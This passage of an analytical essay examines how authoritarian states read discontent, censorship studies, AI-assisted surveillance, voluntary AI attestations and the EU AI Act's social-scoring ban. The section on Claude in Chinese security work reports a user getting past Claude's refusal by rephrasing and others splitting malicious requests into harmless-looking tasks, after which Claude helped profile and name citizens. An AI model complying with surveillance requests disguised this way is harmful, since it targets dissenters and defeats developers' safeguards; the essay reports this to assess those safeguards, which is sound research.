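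Gehlbach and colleagues turn this into a model in which citizens hide their opposition when the penalty exceeds the discomfort of pretending, which is close to the rule in the two towns. Suppose the ruler and the opposition both start out thinking there is a 40% chance that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always gets a cheering crowd. If an unpopular ruler gets one only 10% of the time, hearing cheers should raise their estimate to 87%. If fear makes crowds cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 43%.

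In the model, more powerful dictators do not always have more reason to be afraid, contrary to Wintrobe's conclusion. A very repressive ruler learns almost nothing from cheers but can deploy the security forces easily, and does so whether or not there is a threat. At low levels of repression, both sides can believe the cheers, so the opposition does not mount a challenge. The danger arises at intermediate levels, provided that the ruler was unlikely to be popular in the first place. The ruler then trusts the cheers but the opposition does not, so an unpopular ruler may fall.

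A government with enough force might therefore survive even if it cannot read discontent, but it may still make serious mistakes. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones and becomes more likely to choose a bad policy.

Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that partly competitive elections can ease the dilemma. Such elections reveal some discontent in a controlled way, and a win discourages challengers even though fraud may have contributed to it. In an earlier version, also called *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) argued that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship. Social scoring brings a government closer to this control, since officials can change a deduction in a database. But they choose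 only the penalty, and to predict how much self-censorship it will produce, they must already know how people feel.

### Officials and citizens who distort the figures

Even an accurate measure can become less accurate once careers depend on it. China's government considers the number of protests when it evaluates local officials. A county head who needs fewer petitions can settle the grievances, stop the petitioners from travelling, or leave petitions out of the record. All three improve the figures equally, but only settling the grievances reduces discontent.

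The distortion can also go the other way. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that officials may underreport incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have a reason to overstate its reliability. A points scheme run by local officials would have the same weakness, because every deduction for a protest would be evidence of unrest in their own district.

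Citizens adapt as well. Chinese internet users mock the official slogan "harmonious society" by writing "river crab", which sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese. Some protesters in November 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, leaving censors no words to search for. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect such tactics with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If officials treat a certain phrase as a sign of discontent, they may soon see it less often without anyone having become happier.

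### Criticism that censors leave online

The best evidence that an authoritarian government can learn about discontent comes from places where it keeps the penalties for speaking low. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly which ones disappeared. Censors deleted about 13% of the posts. Harsh criticism of the government or its leaders did not make deletion more likely.

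Censors targeted posts about events that might bring people together. During bursts of discussion about such events, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policy it was 1 point lower, and during bursts about other news it was 4 points lower. Censors even removed local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising people. Kuran's theory helps explain this. As *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) puts it, public information is dangerous to a ruler when it shows citizens what others know and are likely to do.

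Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined how much a government could learn from the posts that remain. They had 13.2 billion posts published between 2009 and 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Their simple alarm went off whenever someone in a prefecture used a word linked to strikes. It gave a day's warning of 115 out of 130 strikes. But it also went off on 30% of days across the prefectures they studied, so an alarm that went off at random just as often would have caught about 39. They estimated that reading three years of flagged posts would take 2,080 hours, or about 18 hours for each strike found.

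Officials have used such warnings. In May 2013, people in Chengdu called online for a Saturday protest against a chemical plant. The city government turned that weekend into working days and ordered students to attend school. A few hundred people protested, while more than 10,000 joined a similar protest in Kunming on the same day.

Posts can also help Beijing get around local officials who control the local press and internal reports, though they are an uneven guide to individual officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who were later charged with corruption with 480 similar officials who weren't. At least one post had linked 192 of the 680 to corruption, and 67 of those (35%) were later charged, only a little above the 29% charged in the whole sample. The number of accusations was more informative, averaging 3.9 for the charged officials and 0.4 for the others in the months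 before a charge.

These posts were informative partly because people were not very afraid to write them. Users who wrote about protests or corruption went on posting about as much as other users, which suggests that the authorities did not close their accounts on a large scale. Qin and colleagues think the central government deliberately tolerates such posts, because removing them all would make it harder to notice problems before they became threatening. This motive is an inference, and leaving criticism online also saves the government the work of deleting it.

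The same research suggests that Beijing could learn a lot about corrupt county officials and polluting factories, but much less about whether people wanted the Party to remain in power. Few posts criticised the top national leaders, and neither study can measure what people kept to themselves. Tolerance also had a drawback for the government. *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, a later paper by Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), found that social media helped protests and strikes spread from city to city between 2009 and 2017, despite censorship.

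A social score that deducted points for critical posts would discourage the speech that made this monitoring possible. The government might face fewer protests but have less warning of those that still happened.

### Does AI make discontent easier to read?

AI lets a government examine far more of what people say and do in private, which is attractive because private conduct is harder to fake. Someone who applauds a leader at a rally may still search for banned news at home or move savings abroad. Xiao (2019) wrote in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that Chinese officials could use big data to anticipate protests and surges in public opinion. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes the Chinese Communist Party using AI, including large language models, to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance.

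AI might also reduce distortion by officials. A speaker in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, an interview published by Truex, suggests that governments could rely less on human agents whose interests differ from their own. Beijing already did something somewhat similar when it used Weibo to watch local officials. AI helps less where it still depends on police reports or petition records that those officials compile.

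People may also change their private conduct once they learn that someone is watching. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law (2026) recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, which vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that tighter control leads people to censor themselves or use coded language, leaving fewer examples for training censorship software. Human reviewers therefore still decide ambiguous cases.

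The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which tests it with Chinese censorship data. An earlier version of the study used 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese company's model for rating political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Yang found that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs it. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem, though data from freer countries helped. Law is more doubtful about foreign data because people on Western platforms rarely use the same codes.

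Yang tests whether software can recognise a sensitive post, which is easier than estimating how many people are discontented. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider the harder task of finding unknown opponents. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99% accurate, it will catch nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. They overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change this, because at 99.99% accuracy there would be about 100 false alarms, few enough for a police force to check. Their argument that opponents will change their behaviour in response is stronger.

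A government that wanted to know only how many people were discontented could tolerate many more mistakes. Suppose software flags 90% of discontented people and 10% of everyone else. If it flags 26% of a town, officials can work out that 20% of residents are discontented. But to know those rates, they need a sample of people whose real opinions they already know, and fear makes such a sample hard to obtain.

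Better software cannot distinguish town A from town B if their records are identical. It needs another source in which the towns differ, such as private messages, and that source will stay informative only while people feel safe using it. Officials could try to punish people for private remarks and hide the reason, but a penalty would not deter such remarks if people didn't know what it was for.

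## What does AI add?

AI mostly saves labour. Governments used to need staff to watch people, work out who they were and write up their files. Language models (programs that can read, summarise and write text) now do much of this work, which raises p, the chance that the authorities identify a dissenter. AI has less effect on L, the loss that follows, because officials still decide what to withhold. Security services in several countries already use such models to identify critics, though the known cases involve dossiers and lists of targets, not scores that a bank or railway checks.

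### What the software does at each step

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic, an American AI developer, can examine how customers use its model, Claude. It found people linked to governments in China, Iran and Mali using Claude to build or run surveillance systems.

In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to do work that would normally have needed a team of engineers. The consultant built Lakana 360, a platform that collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. Claude wrote the software but did not analyse anyone's calls.

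Social media posts needed human readers too, because keyword filters miss irony and code words and flag many irrelevant posts. A language model can judge what a post means. One commercial vendor gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and got back each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, which would have taken a person about 430 hours to read at ten seconds each, and picked out 39 opposition accounts.

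To identify a stranger, an officer once had to compare photographs or ask an informer. Face-matching software turns each face into a string of numbers and looks for the nearest match in a register. Argentine police use it this way with footage. Larger registers produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of 25 million faces brings up about 25 wrong people, and someone has to choose among them.

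AI can also help identify people without face recognition. Lakana 360 recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards and matches them against the national biometric register. A unit in the Iranian city of Qom had Claude build tools that reveal who is behind a phone number or messaging account. It also built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested users' identities from social networks. These tools weaken the protection that pseudonyms give online critics.

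The largest reported saving is in writing files. Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts now consists of a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If it produces 2,000 a month and each would take an analyst a day, the same output without AI would require about 90 analysts. Anthropic does not give the cost of either method, and quick summaries of public sources may be much less detailed than the files they replaced.

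AI adds least to linkage, which depends mainly on laws, contracts and shared identifiers. China's railways checked the court list of defaulters before language models could write a dossier. But software can help join different agencies' records. Hong Kong's government announced in September 2026 that it would build an "AI City Brain" to combine departments' data in real time. An official said the system was not for surveilling individuals, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), but the plan includes a police-led platform for major incidents.

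The same kind of engineering can remove a legal safeguard. Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records can be disclosed. The consultant dropped the warrant check from the part of Lakana 360 that writes a dossier on any phone number, so the intelligence service's staff can request a dossier without proving they have an order.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Becker's analysis implies that lower costs alone can change how a state punishes. They may also extend surveillance to minor critics who previously didn't justify a day of an analyst's time.

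### Why most alarms would be false

Governments rarely publish error rates for such systems, so the figures in this example are assumed. Suppose a system screens 25 million phone users for 5,000 protest organisers. It flags 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag 4,750 organisers and about 25,000 other people, so 84% of the people it flags are not organisers.

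A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it confirms 95% of the real organisers and wrongly confirms 5% of the bystanders, about 4,510 organisers and 1,250 bystanders remain flagged. But a second model that reads the same messages will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so a useful check needs different evidence or a person who knows the case.

These errors would barely weaken deterrence. If everyone flagged by the first check loses 1,200, an organiser can expect to lose 1,140 and a bystander only 1.20. The government would punish about five innocent people for each organiser, yet the expected penalty for organising would be almost as high as under a perfect system. A government that does not care about the bystanders therefore has little reason to reduce the errors. It may have more reason if the public learns who the victims are, because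 people who hear mostly about innocent people being punished may conclude that staying quiet does not protect them.

Some Chinese proposals would produce many more false alarms. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* describes patents that treat prolonged unemployment, homelessness or staying at home for more than seven days as signs of danger. If 5% of those 25 million people met one of these criteria, a system using them would flag 1.25 million. A university in Chongqing has developed a system specifically to monitor petitioners.

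Researchers also want to use language models for prediction. In August 2025, Guizhou Normal University suggested OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" of a system for forecasting "social governance incidents", according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). That month, China's State Council called for people and AI to work together on security, including through early warning systems. A patent or a university proposal does not prove that any police force uses the system or that its forecasts are accurate.

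### Claude in Chinese security work

The Chinese cases in Anthropic's report are closer to everyday police work. The users of one group of accounts compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong. Their templates had space for each target's scandals and "grab handles", Chinese officials' term for leverage over a person. They collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

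Other accounts were used for "stability maintenance" work. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for this work. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

In the clearest example of selecting people for punishment, a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly stability report. Claude refused at first, but after the student rephrased the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included intercepting petitioners before they could complain, summoning people for coercive questioning and watching their movements. The Golden Shield alerts allowed the same kind of intervention, but here a model helped choose the targets.

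In one smaller operation, a contractor, probably working for government clients, used Claude to score foreign news articles by political sensitivity and rewrite them in official language. The system handled 15 to 30 or more articles a day, few enough for one person to read. The model mainly saved time writing briefings.

Anthropic had direct evidence of what these users asked for and what Claude produced, but it is less certain who employed them. It has medium confidence that a contractor ran the news-scoring operation, and only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security ran another operation, which tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The report does not establish whether the police acted against the ten citizens. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, so we cannot tell from them how common such use is.

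Human Rights in China points to a similar, earlier disclosure by OpenAI that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports about operations against dissidents. In both companies' cases, the threatened consequences came from police and intelligence officers. Neither disclosure describes anyone losing a train ticket or a loan because of a model's output.

### American visas and protest monitoring

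Since 2025, the United States government has revoked visas and tried to deport foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian advocacy. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025. According to Global Freedom of Expression (2025), they alleged that a social media surveillance programme called "Catch and Revoke" used AI to flag speech critical of Israel.

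After a trial, Judge William Young found that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens for this advocacy in order to chill speech. On 30 September 2025 he ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, as the plaintiffs' lawyers explain in the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) quotes his finding that officials wanted to terrorise pro-Palestinians "into silence because their views were unwelcome".

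In January 2026, Young set the policy aside and unsealed internal government documents from the trial. *Judge warns administration against changing immigration status of students who sued* (Romero, 2026) reported that members of the groups that sued could seek immediate relief if the government tried to change their status. The appeals court has since suspended that protection and has yet to hear the rest of the appeal.

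A second judge reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by Stanford University's student newspaper. PBS's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026) reports that the newspaper argued international students were afraid to speak out because of the deportation threat. The lawsuit, *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), challenged both the provision officials used for deportations and the one they used to revoke visas. On 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise ruled for the newspaper. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Daily wins free speech lawsuit against Trump administration* reports that Wise found officials had restricted protected speech because of its content and viewpoint.

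The courts have therefore found an unlawful penalty for speech, subject to appeal in Young's case. How much AI contributed is a separate question. A Homeland Security official testified at the 2025 trial that many of the names its analysts checked came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel, so people had already done much of the searching. The constitutional objection concerns the reason for the penalty, so it would be the same if a clerk had found every post by hand.

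AI could still change how many people face that penalty. A foreign student can lose a degree, a job and a home through one visa decision, so the price of dissent is high even when p is small. If software lets officials screen every visa holder's posts, students can no longer count on being too obscure to notice. The Knight Institute reports that some noncitizens withdrew from academic conferences or stayed away from protests. That account comes from the plaintiffs' side, but it is what we would expect if the price of dissent were high.

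Evidence about American citizens is thinner. A Minnesota woman who had been observing immigration agents said in a January 2026 court declaration that an agent addressed her by name and told her they had facial recognition. Three days after that encounter, she learned that she had lost Global Entry, a programme that speeds approved travellers through border checks. The timing is suspicious, but it does not establish why she lost it or whether a face match led to the decision. In Maine the same month, an agent told a woman filming him that she would go into a database of domestic terrorists, but the Department of Homeland Security denied having one.

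Losing Global Entry means longer queues, which is minor compared with deportation. But if officials withdrew it because she had observed them, they restricted her travel for lawful conduct and without a trial, as a blacklist does. The agent's remark may have deterred her more than the queues, because it showed her that the government knew who she was.

### A Chinese scholar's case for and against AI ratings

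In a study published in October 2026, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, examined what AI could do for China's own rating systems. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises the study, based on a South China Morning Post report. Lin describes systems that turn people's online and offline activities into scores, which officials use to assess risks and predict behaviour.

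Lin argues that AI could improve risk assessment, make agencies more efficient, and help them notice what citizens need and direct resources there. Lin cites a platform in Anhui province that combines agencies' data to find people on low incomes and improve welfare delivery. Such a system could help someone who never applied for welfare because the forms were too difficult.

Lin warns of opacity, discrimination and mass surveillance. Poor data or a badly designed model can produce unfair assessments, and detailed profiles could turn a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. Lin also observes that a rating may affect people's healthcare, loans or access to government programmes without appearing to change their legal rights. A person treated worse in this way may have no formal decision to appeal against.

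Anhui's database finds people who need welfare, so it also identifies those who would suffer most from losing it. A government would want that information before making a threat like Argentina's. There is no sign that Anhui has used its platform this way. Lin proposes three safeguards: transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on administrative power. Better algorithms would reduce mistakes, but only the limits on power would stop officials from accurately identifying critics and withholding their benefits.

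### How people might volunteer to be scored

Steven Veld argues in AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) that social scoring could also arise without a government ordering it. People already give AI assistants access to their messages, calendars and bank accounts because this makes the assistants more useful. An assistant could use this data to issue an attestation, a statement vouching for its user's character or conduct. A tenant might show one to a landlord, or someone might ask for one before agreeing to a date.

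Veld's argument relies on "unraveling", which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described in two papers in 1981. Suppose five people with reliability of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 apply for similar flats. The landlord can't observe their reliability, so he treats each applicant according to his best estimate. If nobody discloses their reliability, he treats everyone as a 60, the average. Now suppose each applicant can prove their reliability at no cost.

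| Applicants who are still silent | How the landlord treats silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 100 and 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

The two most reliable applicants disclose because they are better than average. This lowers the average of those still silent, which gives the next applicant a reason to disclose. In the end only the least reliable applicant is silent, and the landlord can infer that person's value anyway. Although disclosure was voluntary, the applicants with values of 40 and 20 are worse off than when everyone kept quiet. The applicant with 60 is also worse off if disclosing is even slightly burdensome.

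Veld argues that such disclosure is missing from most of life because it is costly and its credibility is doubtful. Suppose proving one's reliability costs 25, in the same units. The applicants with 100 and 80 still disclose, but the one with 60 would get 35 by disclosing and 40 by staying silent. Three people keep their privacy, and their silence is not very suspicious. If the cost falls to 5, everyone except the least reliable applicant discloses.

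Doubt can also keep applicants from disclosing. Suppose disclosure costs 12 and the landlord only half believes the evidence. If the applicant with 60 discloses, they get 50, halfway between the claimed 60 and the average of 40 for those who stay silent. The gain of 10 is less than the cost, so the applicant stays silent. If the landlord fully believed the evidence, the gain would be 20 and the applicant would disclose.

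AI could reduce both frictions. An assistant that already holds the data could write an attestation with almost no effort from the user, and one that sees most of a person's life would be harder to fool than a referee chosen by the applicant. Veld expects the first uses to be narrow, such as confirming a contractor's past projects or a claim on a dating profile. Smart glasses and earbuds could later give the assistant near-constant access to what people see and hear.

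The same data include private political conversations, which creates a danger for dissent. An employer who asks only for a judgement of "reliability" may receive one that reflects the applicant's politics, and would be unable to tell. This would bundle politics with reliability without any government involvement. People might then avoid controversial conversations near their assistants, producing the conformity that Penney and Schneier expect from official surveillance.

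### Where the unraveling argument may fail

Veld uses car insurance as evidence that people will disclose, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they will. More than 21 million American drivers share driving data with insurers in return for discounts of up to 40%. The data are cheap to collect and hard to fake, so the theory predicts that nearly everyone should share them, yet about nine in ten of the country's more than 230 million licensed drivers do not. Some of them probably dislike being watched enough to forgo the discount. That dislike discourages disclosure just as an expense would, and AI does not remove it. As long as many good drivers withhold their data for that reason, insurers can infer little about how someone drives from the fact that they haven't shared.

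People can also limit what the assistant sees, for example by using it at work but leaving it at home in the evening, or by discussing politics on another phone. Veld replies that this will be hard to keep up as assistants become more useful, and that employers and landlords will give more weight to attestations based on fuller data. But to do that, they have to know how complete the data are. An assistant can report that it observed someone for fourteen hours a day without knowing what happened during the other ten.

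Attestations might also become flattering. People choose their assistants, and a company whose assistant gave honest but damaging references would lose customers to one whose assistant was kinder. Job references have a similar weakness. Once landlords learned that every applicant came with high praise, they would ignore the attestations, and the pressure to disclose would fade. An independent examiner could prevent this, but it would need access to the same private data.

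The unraveling argument is weakest for politics in a divided society, because it requires applicants to agree on which results are good. Everyone wants to look like a reliable tenant, but some employers would welcome a protester and others would reject one, so staying silent about politics need not look bad to all of them. Many landlords and lenders would have no reason to ask about politics, as in Tirole's account of private ratings. The argument is much stronger if one employer dominates or the state rewards loyalty, because applicants then know which answer will help them. Loyal people would volunteer proof first, and everyone else would come under suspicion.

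Veld argues that privacy laws cannot stop people from choosing to disclose. That may be true of laws that protect people only from unwanted collection. But a legislature could ban landlords and employers from asking for attestations or using them, which would remove the reward for disclosing. Voluntary scoring is still a forecast, and car insurance suggests that only some people could take part for a long time, even where the technology works.

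### What AI developers forbid

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, including scoring activists, journalists and political dissidents or building dossiers on them. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, prohibits social scoring. These rules fit the Chinese and Iranian cases well. Anthropic's ban on non-consensual profiling fits Veld's scenario much less well, because a tenant who asks an assistant for a character reference has consented to the profiling, even if refusing would mean losing the flat.

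Developers enforce their rules by training models to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use them and closing accounts. This sometimes stops a project early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and found no evidence that the later stages of the project had reached real targets. Anthropic also shares identifying details about banned users with other companies so that they can look for the same people.

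Refusals are less dependable. The police academy student got past one by rephrasing, and Anthropic describes another Chinese operation in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. In Iran, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many requests to write surveillance software. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who was building spying tools, but the user had more success after splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Claude may not be able to tell why someone wants a database repaired or a web page built.

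Most of this enforcement is impossible with models that anyone can download. Developers can attach rules to a model's licence, but once it runs on a police force's own computers, they cannot see what it is asked to do or cut off access. Users can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests. Klein told Axios that some actors had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards made Claude too inconvenient. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, which suggests that a government does not need the best available system.

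In Mali, Anthropic could ban the consultant and stop further help with design, but it could not switch off Lakana 360. The intelligence service runs the platform on its own premises, along with the models that write its dossiers.

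## Which laws forbid social scoring, and what would they catch?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct ban on social scoring, but it probably would not have stopped Suining's points, China's defaulter list, Argentina's welfare threat or Zhengzhou's red codes. The ban covers certain scores that organisations produce with AI, but officials in these places relied mostly on fixed rules, lists and their own decisions. Older laws on data protection, free speech and fair procedure deal better with these methods, at least where courts can enforce them against the government.

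### The European ban, element by element

The first proposal, in 2021, covered only public authorities that scored people's "trustworthiness". The final text, Article 5(1)(c), also covers private firms and drops that word. It applies when three conditions are all true:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
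3. The score leads to harmful or unfavourable treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The ban applies only to AI systems, and under Recital 12 of the Act, software that only carries out rules written entirely by people is not AI. A city could therefore use a spreadsheet to deduct 50 points for a drunk-driving conviction without falling under the ban. It would be using AI if it had a language model decide which residents' posts were misinformation.

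The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the other conditions are broad. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a blacklist can count. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts, obeying traffic rules and dealing with the police. Protest is not among the examples but clearly fits. The condition that scoring cover a period of time is meant to exclude a one-off rating based on data from one specific context, though the Commission warns against letting organisations use this to avoid the ban.

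The AI score must play a "sufficiently important role" in the decision, but it need not be the only reason for the harm. The ban can apply even when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. Rewards can also count, because favouring some people puts others at a disadvantage. An EU city that copied Rongcheng's perks for high-scoring residents might therefore have to justify them.

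The Commission's examples of using data from an unrelated context include a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media, and a life insurer that sets premiums using a customer's bank spending. Its example of disproportionate treatment is a municipality that lowers residents' trustworthiness scores partly for returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day and volunteering too little, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores.

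Much ordinary scoring remains legal. A lender can use income and debts to judge whether someone will repay, and a car insurer can charge more if a device in the car records speeding. Police can combine data from many parts of a person's life if the data are relevant to specific offences and the consequences are proportionate. Platforms can profile users for safety. Mac Síthigh and Siems describe Facebook's internal rating of each user's trustworthiness, which would probably be allowed if Facebook used it only to enforce its own rules.

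Recital 31 also protects "lawful evaluation practices" that serve a specific purpose. A parliament might therefore try to legalise a political score by statute. The Commission says national law must itself comply with EU law, which protects expression and assembly, so the government would have to defend the statute in court. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are high.

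*Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* argues that the ban affects scoring that Europeans already do, and is not, as some people believe, just a vague precaution against a future authoritarian government. The Commission's examples support the article, since several resemble systems that Dutch and Polish authorities used on welfare claimants and unemployed people.

The Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for national security. The Court of Justice defines national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The Act still covers ordinary policing, and any system used for both policing and national security. An intelligence service could score protesters for its own use without breaking the Act, but the Act should apply once a welfare office started using the scores.

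### Dates, fines and enforcement

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules on penalties on 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Lawyers disagree about when regulators could start investigating. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 as the start of enforcement too. But Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* points out that the chapter on market surveillance had no early start date, so the full powers did not apply until August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) takes the same position. The Commission's AI Office also gained powers to enforce the bans in August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

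Regulators can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, so a city might break the ban without being fined, although a regulator could still order it to stop. Anyone can complain to the national regulator, and the organisation then has to show that its scoring is legitimate.

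The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement of the social scoring ban by March 2026. This is weak evidence of compliance, because many countries had barely set up their regulators. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that only eight of the 27 national contact points were on the Commission's list that month, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

The amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026 left Article 5(1)(c) unchanged. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They also postponed the "high-risk" AI rules for credit scoring and for deciding who is entitled to benefits until December 2027. Many systems that escape the social scoring ban will therefore operate for another year without the Act's requirements for risk management and human oversight.

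Most member states told the Commission they saw no need to change the list of banned practices, mainly because they had little experience with it. Some respondents to a public consultation said the high-risk list did not clearly cover AI that screens tenants, and others wanted it to include AI used in debt collection. The Commission is monitoring both uses.

### Four cases under the test

The Act does not bind officials in Suining or Buenos Aires, so suppose that a government inside the EU did the same things.

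| Scheme | Does AI produce the score? | Evaluation over time? | Unrelated or disproportionate harm? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal points | Not if clerks apply a fixed table | Yes | Yes | Only if AI does much of the scoring |
| Court defaulter list | No, a judge decides | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably not |
| Argentine welfare threat | No, software only helps identify people | No, one act is enough | Yes | Probably not |
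| Zhengzhou red codes | No, officials chose the people | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |

The municipal scheme comes closest, since it differs from the Commission's library-book example only in how the city calculates the score. A small town could avoid the ban by having clerks judge the posts. That would be expensive for a large city with thousands of posts to judge each day, so the ban would at least limit the scale of such a scheme.

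The result for the defaulter list could change if a court used AI to analyse months of payments and predict which debtors were hiding money. The argument would then be about whether the penalty was proportionate. A flight ban might be proportionate for someone who hides millions, but hardly for someone who owes a few hundred euros.

Argentina's threat easily meets the harm condition, because blocking a road has nothing to do with whether someone needs welfare. But the penalty was for a single act, and face matching would only have identified who was there. If the ministry had used AI to count each recipient's marches over a year and cut off those who marched most often, the ban would probably apply.

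Other parts of Article 5 could make it harder to identify marchers. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. The Act also forbids AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its database. The restriction on live recognition doesn't cover matching faces in footage afterwards, which is what Argentina's security ministry says its officers do.

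The Zhengzhou app classified people by where they had been, and the Commission counts misusing an AI system as using it. But two officials selected the depositors from bank records, and the app only displayed the colour they had chosen. If a model had picked out likely protesters from their messages and travel bookings, the same red codes would probably have been illegal.

A government can therefore keep the price of dissent high without breaking this ban, because the price is the same whether an official or a model decides, and whether or not anyone keeps a running score.

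### Credit scores and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to ordinary software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, the German credit agency. Schufa argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision.

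In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the opposite ruling, Schufa would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have done so. The same reasoning should apply to a landlord who relies heavily on an AI assistant's attestation. But Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A tenant might consent, though a regulator could doubt that the consent was free if refusing meant losing the flat.

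A later case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit score. The Court held that people have a right to a meaningful explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a score. This right would undermine bundling, because a dissenter could use the explanation to show strangers that a bad score reflected politics.

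The GDPR also limits the use of data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. Using a health app to stop bank customers from travelling would break that rule, no matter who chose which customers to stop. The GDPR gives political opinions special protection, but it makes an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public", which could include a critical post. Separate rules give the police more freedom to use data.

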